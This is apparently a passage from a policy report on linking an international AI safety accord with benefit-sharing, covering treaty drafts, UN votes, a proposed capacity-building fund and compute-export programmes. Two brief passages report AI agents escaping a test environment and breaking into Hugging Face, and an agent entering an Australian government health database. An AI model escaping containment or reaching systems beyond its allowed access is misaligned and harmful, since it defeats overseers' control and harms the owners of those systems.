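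*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety" and sets out what recipient countries need to have in place first. Under this definition, safety governs what donors hand over and how recipients use it. A country could meet such conditions, for example by protecting a model from theft, without promising to report incidents. The framework could therefore make a fund safer without bringing new members into an accord.

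### Access to chips as the inducement

Some proposals offer members the right to buy or own advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import advanced chips. It also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train a frontier model. People in participating countries could use the model online, either directly or through licensed local firms. The paper gives much less attention to countries outside the partnership, discussing sharing with the Global South in a footnote that makes the moral case for it.

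A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues review, uses trade in AI products in a similar way. An international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. This inducement needs no donor funding, but it works only if the large markets join. For a poor country with few AI products to sell, it would mainly be a threat to imports.

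The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods, has drafted the most restrictive text. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires states to report runs above 10²² in advance. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under international monitoring. The treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Although it aims to prevent a single catastrophe, it would constrain national policy much more than the narrow accord imagined in this report.

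Only parties could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally go ahead, with tracking, and sales to outsiders would normally be refused.

In an essay defending a closely related agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes both inducements to join and penalties for staying out. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful AI applications. Richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and share the costs of monitoring. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to chips and could face import bans on their AI services.

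The treaty draft is less generous than the essay. It makes penalties legally binding but leaves most of the help voluntary. Members have no right to time on one another's clusters, and a party can use a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. Compulsory dues, on a scale based on the UN's, would fund the new agency's regular budget, while capacity-building would depend on voluntary contributions.

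It would also require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, under inspection, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This would stop the state from starting a dangerous project with chips it got as a member, but it would weaken a recipient's threat to leave even more than a long notice period does.

### Benefits with no condition attached

A safety treaty can include a benefit clause without linking the benefits to its safety rules. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines a limit on training compute with a short article on sharing benefits. Each party undertakes to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The article names no fund, payer, amount or deadline, and it does not make help depend on compliance. A country that received nothing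 would struggle to prove that anyone had broken the article, yet the article would still widen the treaty's subject by giving the parties a reason to debate development at their meetings.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no provisions for sharing benefits such as aid or access. It would require government AI safety institutes to audit models above a compute threshold, and member states to pause development when an institute found the risk unacceptable. Companies would also undergo security and governance audits, and cloud providers would have to identify large customers and report how much compute they use. The treaty is called conditional because permission to keep developing a model depends on the audits.

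The same paper reviews three possible inducements: a joint research laboratory, benefit-sharing and trade. It describes the last two as the most promising, citing research that found treaties on trade or finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms, have worked better than others. It does not specify who would pay or which document would contain the offer. A government could add a benefit-sharing instrument to this treaty without changing the treaty's text, but the instrument would still need to be drafted.

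### One framework with several parts

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a parent treaty with separate protocols. The convention would state three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about AI's future.

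Three possible protocols cover the benefits. The first would widen access, since only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. The second would fund global public goods, such as vaccines, that companies have too little reason to provide. The third would redistribute income. The paper does not settle who would pay, but it argues that governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour redistribution if they commit before the gains arrive. Its example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world economic output.

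The public-safety protocol would sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence under common standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop those that pose an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. The safety protocol would come first, starting with a core group of countries.

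This order suits frontier states because they would not have to wait for agreement on redistribution. Countries that mainly want the benefits could see the safety rules in force for years before anyone drafts the income protocol. They would keep some leverage by staying out of the safety protocol in the meantime. But under the proposal that protocol should eventually apply universally, and a country pressured to join early would have nothing firm to bargain for.

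Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a hybrid convention with a wide scope and specific duties on the issues where states already agree. They also suggest market access and benefit-sharing as inducements to join. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the convention would list its planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. This timetable would only be a promise to negotiate, but it might help because a missed date would be visible.

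The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" that would merge scattered initiatives into one framework instrument with annexes. It lists the unequal distribution of AI's benefits among the problems the Roadmap should address. Governments could then bargain over safety and access together, but the safety rules would no longer be protected by being in a separate text.

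The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also favours a central structure. The conference is a China-based organisation, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the project. They propose a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that would coordinate standards, share warnings of AI risks and organise joint emergency responses, such as halting a dangerous experiment. International conventions could gradually make some of these duties binding.

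On the benefit side, the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks would set up AI development funds. Poorer countries would also get long-term help with training and regulation, and controlled access to compute, data and algorithms. The recommendations do not make this money conditional on safety compliance, or the safety duties conditional on the money. But the report does propose regular public reviews of whether governments keep their commitments on both rules and development assistance, with consequences for their international reputation. A donor that did not pay would face the same review process as a member that broke a safety rule. This political tie is more even-handed than a one-way condition, but it is unclear whether a bad review would embarrass a large donor enough to change its budget.

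### The ties compared

| Type of tie | Proposal | Main benefit | Where the benefit sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | In the same package as the safety rules |
| One-way condition | *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | AI systems from a shared body | In a body whose members accept safety rules |
| One-way condition | *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Chip imports | In a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
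| One-way condition for chips, none for aid | MIRI | Right to own and trade AI chips; voluntary aid | In the safety treaty |
| One-way condition, as an option | Dennis and colleagues | Resources, model access or a share of profits | Not decided |
| Safety conditions on the benefits themselves | Adan and colleagues | Redistribution, technology and training | In one framework with non-proliferation |
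| Political | World Internet Conference | Development funds and long-term training | In funds at the UN and development banks |
| Not settled | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Access, public goods and income | In protocols separate from the safety protocol |
| None | Miotti and Wasil | Good-faith effort to share benefits | In an article of the safety treaty |
| None | Scholefield and colleagues | Possible inducement only | Outside the treaty, with no text of its own |

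None of these proposals fully pairs a narrow safety accord with separate benefit-sharing instruments. The CIGI protocols would be separate texts, but they would share a parent treaty that already lists benefit-sharing among its aims. The World Internet Conference's funds would probably need their own charters, which would make them legally separate, but the report places safety and development under one UN platform. Scholefield and colleagues propose a narrow accord without a benefit-sharing instrument.

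MIRI also expects governments to divide its draft among several treaties, citing nuclear arms control, where separate agreements created the IAEA, limited the spread of weapons and reduced arsenals. Although those agreements serve different functions, the IAEA's statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both combine safety rules with promises about peaceful nuclear energy.

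## What have governments agreed and disputed at the UN on AI capacity-building?

Most of the proposals leave who pays to a later negotiation. A version of that negotiation has been going on at the UN since 2024. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, has adopted three resolutions on AI that support helping countries without an AI industry, and the Secretary-General has sketched a fund that might pay for some of that help. So far, none of this obliges any government to provide money or chips.

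The reason is partly legal. An Assembly resolution is a recommendation, except on some internal matters, such as setting the UN's budget, creating UN bodies, appointing people to them and giving the Secretary-General tasks. A paragraph urging rich countries to share computing power has no legal force, however many of them support it, while a paragraph creating a panel of experts takes effect when the Assembly adopts it.

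### Three resolutions without a vote

The United States led the first resolution, 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. According to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), more than 120 other governments backed it and it passed without a vote. The resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but "safe" has a much wider meaning there than in a narrow safety accord, covering human rights, privacy, bias and the UN's 17 development goals. It excludes military systems. Its closest equivalent to a safety duty is a call for governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Assembly also asked governments to help developing countries gain access to AI, without specifying how much help or from whom.

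China led the second resolution, 78/311, which was adopted on 1 July 2024 and deals entirely with capacity-building. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, counts 140 supporters and describes a call to widen developing countries' access to AI. The Assembly also asked for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that suits China because it faces American limits on chip exports. Like the American text, the resolution was non-binding and passed by consensus, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* notes. China had been among the 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one.

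Within four months, the two rivals each endorsed the other's text, one mainly about trustworthy AI and the other about access. This looks a little like a parallel-track bargain, but neither text required its supporters to give anything up, and there is no public sign that either government traded its support for the other's.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. It called for a scientific panel on AI, a global dialogue on AI governance and a report on how to finance capacity-building. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The UN press release on this and other decisions, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes a panel of 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities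 and impact, and a dialogue for policy discussion and consensus-building.

This resolution required the Secretary-General to find and recommend the panel's 40 experts, and it requires the panel to report every year. The United Nations scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution places almost no obligations on governments. They may attend the dialogue, which has no power to adopt rules, but they are free to ignore both it and the panel.

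Speeches on the day of adoption already reflected two ideas of capacity-building. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said that the group's flexibility in the negotiations should not be mistaken for giving up its priorities, above all "robust capacity-building". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the panel and the dialogue would themselves build capacity "by fostering shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences". Shared knowledge is useful to ministries but does not fund data centres or regulators' salaries.

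The UN's new bodies also deal with safety and development together, whereas a parallel-track design would separate them. The panel, whose remit covers both, published a preliminary report before the Geneva dialogue of 6–7 July 2026, which more than 30 of its members were due to attend, according to the United Nations. In September it described in detail how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. A narrow accord might well use the panel's findings, but the panel's members must also consider schools and farming.

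### The proposed Global Fund

The idea of a fund came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by ensuring that every region has at least some ability to use and adapt AI. The group had found no existing fund with the scale and mandate to do this. It also proposed a network of training centres and a pool of in-kind donations, such as computing time. The only political return it sought from the fund was the promotion of "habits of cooperation" and common templates for governance.

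Guterres's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the report that the Compact had called for, sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable connections, hardly any specialists and usually no national AI strategy. In tier 1, a university or ministry runs basic computing equipment and tries out a few applications. Countries in tiers 2 and 3 have growing private activity and larger data centres, and tier 4 countries train their own large models. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

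The fund would mainly serve countries at the bottom of this scale, where private investors see too little return. It aims to give each tier 0 country a "minimum irreducible" capacity, consisting of some skills, compute, data and models, a national strategy and links to other countries. Guterres put the initial commitment at $1 billion to $3 billion. He thought this could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, after which development banks would be more willing to lend to them. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and beneficiaries would guide the spending, and independent technical panels would assess projects. The fund could close once it had met its goals.

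These sums are small for the purpose. The UN places 92 states in its categories of vulnerable countries. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million, enough to buy roughly 1,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. A cluster of that size would need almost eight years to reach the imagined accord's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only about a month to reach 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The fund would therefore give a donor worried about havens little cause for concern under the higher threshold, but some under the lower one.

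Other funding promises are often vague. An African AI summit resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the EU announced €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects, mostly for itself. Guterres pointed out that several such announcements had no clear source of funds. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

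#### Where the money might come from

The fund would rely mainly on voluntary gifts from governments and foundations, and Guterres offered several ways to add to them. Big technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one. His precedent is the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, a global health agency, which has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, an AI charge would take over seven years to raise $1 billion. Some governments make the ticket charge compulsory, whereas platforms could stop donating whenever profits fell. Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar gifts, and development banks could add loans.

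Another option is to swap debt for AI capacity. A creditor would cancel part of what a country owes, and the country would spend the same amount on AI skills and infrastructure. The creditor could check milestones such as the number of specialists trained. This might suit a heavily indebted government better than a grant, but only if it had been making payments on the debt, because cancelling a debt that nobody expected to collect frees no money.

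AI development bonds come closest to ensuring that donors keep their pledges. They would follow the model of the bond scheme used by Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Under that scheme, donor governments sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank issues bonds backed by those pledges, and the money from investors funds vaccination immediately. The donors' later payments go to the bondholders. According to Guterres, the scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. An AI version would protect recipients from later budget disputes in donor countries, because the money would already have arrived. But donors could not stop paying if a recipient left the safety accord, because they would owe the money to investors.

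Guterres suggested distributing the money through performance-based grants, modeled on those of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The Global Fund, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, releases money as countries meet agreed targets. For AI, a country would draw up a plan and receive the next payment after reaching a milestone, such as finishing a national strategy.

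Besides the fund, he proposed a platform where donors could coordinate their plans, and a service to match in-kind donations with countries that want them. A company might provide computing credits or training at cost, or below the market price, in exchange for access to new markets and talent. Governments could also open training centres and place them in a UN-supported network. To show that training works, the report cites a German programme for officials, where over 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. This is weak evidence, because the officials who enrol probably come from governments that were already writing a strategy.

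#### Status in late 2026

In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, the top of his earlier range. The Assembly did not reach a decision on the fund in the session that ended in September, so the question passes to the 81st session. By late November no government seems to have publicly pledged money to it, so a country deciding whether to join a safety accord would be unwise to count on the fund.

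### Does any of the money depend on safety?

None of the financing options requires a country to make a safety commitment to receive money. The performance milestones measure AI capacity, such as specialists trained or equipment installed. The closest thing to a condition applies to gifts in kind, which countries would receive at their request and in line with their national strategies and "shared normative commitments". Guterres did not define those commitments. They could mean human rights or the 2024 resolutions, but nothing connects them with incident reports or limits on dangerous models.

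A tier 0 country therefore has the same chance of a grant whether or not it signs a safety accord, so p − q is zero and the fund gives it no incentive to join. The fund would also be a poor fit for donors who wanted to buy safety, because it is for the countries with the fewest chips and specialists. The newer data-centre hosts matter more to an accord, but most would sit in higher tiers and get coordination and gifts in kind.

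The fund could still help an accord by lowering c, the cost of joining. The minimum capacity includes training legislators and regulators, including in how to write risk-based guidelines for industry. A government with a few trained officials could set up an incident-reporting office more cheaply than one with none. The fund could provide this training without attaching conditions or naming the accord in its charter.

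Donors could go further and make "a working incident-reporting office" one of the milestones. The steering committee could easily approve this legally, as part of a country's plan, but it would be harder politically. The fund's guiding principles are national ownership and demand from recipients, and beneficiaries would sit on the committee. They could fairly object that a tier 0 country has few AI incidents to report and more urgent uses for the money. The fund also closes after four years, so it could not reward countries for reporting after that.

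### What governments said in 2026

The consensus of 2024 and 2025 ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

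This was a severe objection to a panel that only writes assessments. The United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution two years before, under a different president. If the present administration will not accept a UN panel of scientists, it is unlikely to pay into a UN fund whose spending it does not control, or to give a UN office the power to receive incident reports. It might accept either outside the UN.

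On the same day Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, repeated the call for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the EU and fifteen other countries including Canada, South Korea and Israel, focused on the panel's scientific independence. In its July statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU welcomed the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to AI governance.

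France, then president of the Security Council, called a separate ministerial meeting on AI safety on 23 September. Unlike the Assembly, the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, so it matters whether AI is within its remit. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI is within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, which helped France's case.

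The meeting was a briefing, and the two frontier states took opposite positions. The United States warned against a drift toward global governance and objected to passing responsibility to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on security. He said the opposing view served an attempt by "certain major powers" to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to the Russian trade report *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026). He named no country but almost certainly meant the United States. Trump had told the Assembly that America was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there.

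Both positions combine a real argument with some self-interest. The American worry about mission creep is reasonable, since the same UN bodies handle safety, rights and development without a firm boundary between them. It also suits the United States, which has three-quarters of the world's computing cluster performance. China's call for UN-led, development-first governance matches what most members say they want, and costs China little while the fund has no donors. Neither government depends on the UN to distribute benefits, as China is promoting its own cooperation organisation and the United States offers AI exports to its partners.

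### The vote of November 2026

In November Russia brought a draft resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its title gave its purpose as supporting the work of the scientific panel and the global dialogue, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The 13-point draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few states and companies, called for wider access for developing countries, and excluded military uses. It also repeated, almost word for word, a sentence on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems from the American resolution of 2024.

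The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, but accounts of the abstentions differ. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), like the other Russian reports, gives 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47. EconoTimes gives the same figure for a trade vote at the same meeting, which suggests a copying error. But 47 would bring the total to 183 delegations, in line with the 184 that voted on trade and the 183 that voted on a text about sand and dust storms, while 42 would bring it to 178. Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November and EconoTimes to the 25th. The mission is probably right, because Sputnik had published the result before midnight in New York on the 24th.

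The draft has committee approval but still needs adoption by the full Assembly, which has the same members and is due to consider it in December 2026. If the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will be a recommendation, like the earlier ones, and will add no money.

Delegations described the dispute very differently. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said Western countries had resisted the passages on sharing technology and development aid and were using pretexts to delay decisions. Western countries mostly objected to the procedure. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. In the explanations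 EconoTimes reports, only the United States criticised the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against.

The record gives some support to the procedural account. Western governments had accepted China's resolution on wider access in July 2024. In 2025, only Argentina and the United States voted against the same committee's regular text on information technology for development, according to UN records. The EU had also welcomed the panel and the dialogue, the two bodies that the Russian draft ostensibly supported. The 57 seem more likely to have objected to Russia and its partners reopening those bodies' mandates than to AI training for poor countries. Even Mexico, which voted in favour, asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given.

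Chumakov's account still has some basis. A clause against monopoly targets the countries that have the leading companies, and a government that dislikes such a clause can always find fault with the procedure. Distrust of Russia must have played some part too, but it can't explain everything, since an August 2025 text on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics in which Russia is the largest member, drew only one vote against and 19 abstentions.

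The American vote against the AI draft is little evidence of how Washington would respond to a safety accord paired with a fund, because the United States usually opposes UN development texts. At the same meeting it also voted against the trade text, which passed by 134 to 3, and the one on dust storms, which passed by 179 to 3. It had opposed several of the committee's other development drafts that week, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

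### Safety and development in separate texts

In the November vote, the committee divided over a development text and over who should steer two UN bodies. The draft did not set safety against development. It had no rules on loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, and nobody is reported to have asked for a safety commitment in return for access, or for access in return for a safety commitment.

This is mildly discouraging for a parallel-track design. The committee's split would not have harmed a safety accord under negotiation elsewhere, but it weakened the benefit-sharing text. Keeping safety duties out of that text did not make it easier to agree on, and a document opposed by 57 governments, including many of the likely donors, is a poor basis for a fund. A benefit-sharing instrument needs its own bargain with those who will pay for it, which Russia and its co-sponsors did not have.

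Developing countries did not vote as a bloc, so the vote is not evidence that donors could bring them into an accord with a single package. The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), from a meeting two months earlier, describes the group and China as two thirds of the world's nations, or about 130 states. Brazil, India and China voted for the draft, but even if all 79 votes in favour had come from the group, some 50 of its members would have abstained, opposed it or stayed away. Their reasons probably differ, and only a few explained them. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and writing its rules. A safety accord could give its smaller members a part in writing the rules only by giving them seats and votes, at some risk to the narrow text.

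Zambia asked for something much cheaper. It abstained because no one had secured the money that developing countries, especially the least developed, need to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue in New York. A safety accord would have its own meetings, and the same governments would struggle to send delegates. The accord's founders could pay for delegates' travel and for training them beforehand. Only members would benefit, because only members would send delegates, so no one would have to write that condition into a development fund.

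## What can compute-access programmes offer, and can they undercut the accord?

Travel funding is cheap, and nobody else has much reason to offer it. Compute costs far more, and rival suppliers already compete to provide it. A recipient could also use compute to train the kind of model that the accord restricts.

### Four forms of access

A government or company can provide compute, or the use of a model that runs on it, in four main ways.

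| Form | Who controls it | How fast the provider can withdraw it | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | The cloud company and whoever pays it | Within hours | Train, adapt and run its own models until the credit runs out |
| Shared regional data centre | The host state and the partners' governing board | Slowly, because partners have to agree to exclude a user | The same, within the centre's access rules and queue |
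| Hosted model | The AI company | At once | Use the model and build applications on it, with little power to change it |
| Chip exports | The buyer, once the chips arrive | The seller can stop new sales at once but can hardly recall old ones | Anything that the number of chips allows |

These are technical limits, and a contract can slow a withdrawal. Clare and colleagues, in their paper on benefit-sharing options, count the flexibility of cloud access as an advantage, since a provider can adjust it to each user and the recipient need not buy hardware. They also describe two levels of cloud service. Infrastructure-as-a-service lets a skilled team control the chips remotely and design a new model. Platform-as-a-service supplies ready-made tools, which would suit a ministry that only wants a working application.

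The comparison offered for a shared data centre is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pool money for machines. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examine the idea that states can govern AI through the compute on their own territory. If that is right, the country hosting a shared data centre gains some power to regulate AI, while its partners gain only computing time.

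A hosted model needs the least from the recipient, but it still costs money. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Clare and colleagues consider lower prices for poorer countries, as some streaming services offer, but customers elsewhere could use a virtual private network to appear local.

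Exported chips give a country the most control, but they also require the most work because the country must supply buildings, electricity and engineers. Without trained people, a large cluster would mostly sit idle. A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards, but this also means they cannot be used to induce a country to join an agreement.

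### Programmes already running

Most public compute programmes serve the country that pays for them. The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, over five years. By late 2025 it counted roughly 38,000 GPUs of various makes. Private cloud companies own the chips, and government subsidies have cut the average rent to about ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour. Start-ups, universities, students and public bodies in India can apply. The scheme also interests people working on access elsewhere. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, a discussion of AI in the Global South focused on India's mission.

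Britain's AI Research Resource, which began with £300 million, is also national. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and mainly serves researchers in Britain.

EuroHPC is closer to what an accord might need. The EU and more than thirty governments use it to buy supercomputers together, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–27. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. Researchers and firms can apply to use the machines if they are in an EU country or in one that has joined certain EU programmes. This membership rule is a precedent for a shared machine that admits only accord members, though the rule is unrelated to AI safety.

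Clare and colleagues point out that public compute schemes are concentrated in high-income countries, so they may widen the gap in access they were meant to narrow. India is an exception. Countries without such a scheme have to rely on foreign suppliers, and the governments most active in supplying compute abroad are the United States and China.

### The American export programme

The United States sells AI abroad through a programme that carries out Executive Order 14320. It was first called the American AI Exports Program, and its name now includes "SI", for Trump's "Super Intelligence". Companies form consortia to offer packages of five layers: chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a package normally meets the American-content test if at least 51% of the hardware's value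 is American. Foreign firms may take part unless they are Chinese or under Chinese control.

The first round drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named 33 consortia led by 19 companies (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). Selection does not bring a contract. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and a chosen package gets faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November, companies can also apply for support with a single deal without offering all five layers.

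Some packages will move little hardware abroad. Salesforce, a business-software company, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud and on American infrastructure. The buyer gets hosted access, which the provider can withdraw as quickly as any other hosted service.

The selection criteria in Mondaq's summary cover export controls, end use, cybersecurity and American policy goals, but not whether the buyer's government has accepted international safety rules. Proposals have a stronger case if they target a market where American involvement could persuade a buyer not to choose Chinese technology. The programme therefore favours countries with more than one supplier, which would be the hardest to attract to an accord by offering compute.

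It is unclear how much the US AI exports programme adds to what companies would sell anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue without help. If it only approves such deals, it hardly changes a country's options. The programme is also a poor substitute for aid, because countries in the UN's Tier 0, which have almost no AI capacity, can afford little of what it offers. Clare and colleagues report that the US export-credit bank approved only about $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help foreign buyers purchase American AI technology.

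Rich buyers have better prospects. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, even $20 billion would buy some 640,000 of them, more than twenty times what a haven would need to reach the imagined accord's threshold in about three months. This is only a rough estimate, because newer chips cost more and are more powerful, but a government with a deal that size has no use for an accord's cloud credits.

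Washington does attach conditions to its chips, mostly about China. On the day it named the consortia, the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access that Chinese ministries objected to. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Macau or 18 other countries access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless they go to American companies that file reports. The rule also formally cancelled an export regime that the previous administration had published in January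 2025 but nobody had enforced.

A country planning a data centre might reasonably worry about rules that change this quickly. But some of the conditions could help an accord. Operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and Malaysia's trade minister had said a few days earlier that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors would want these records, whatever they were collected for.

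### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main offer is an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the founders. These make up 28 of the 29, so nearly all of Europe and North America is outside. Guterres attended the ceremony.

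WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its founders want it to promote both cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". It would therefore combine safety and development in one body, as the UN does. Xinhua's report mentions no budget, chips or cloud time. Signing often does not bind a government immediately, because many governments must first ratify an agreement.

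The most concrete offer accompanying the new 29-country AI cooperation organisation so far is training. A day after the ceremony, Xi announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That is only about 38 places each if shared equally among some 130 developing countries. But Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, so a government does not have to join a safety accord to use them. The offer therefore competes with one of the accord's better incentives for joining.

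WAICO might matter more as a political alternative. A government could join it, say truthfully that it belongs to a body working for safe AI, and accept no duty to report incidents. The reported terms would not stop it from joining the accord as well. But Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, are on Washington's new list of countries that need chip licences. The stated reason is the risk of diversion, and there is no sign that WAICO membership was a factor. The licence rule still makes a Chinese supplier look better to both governments than it did in October.

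### What a rival offer does to the decision to join

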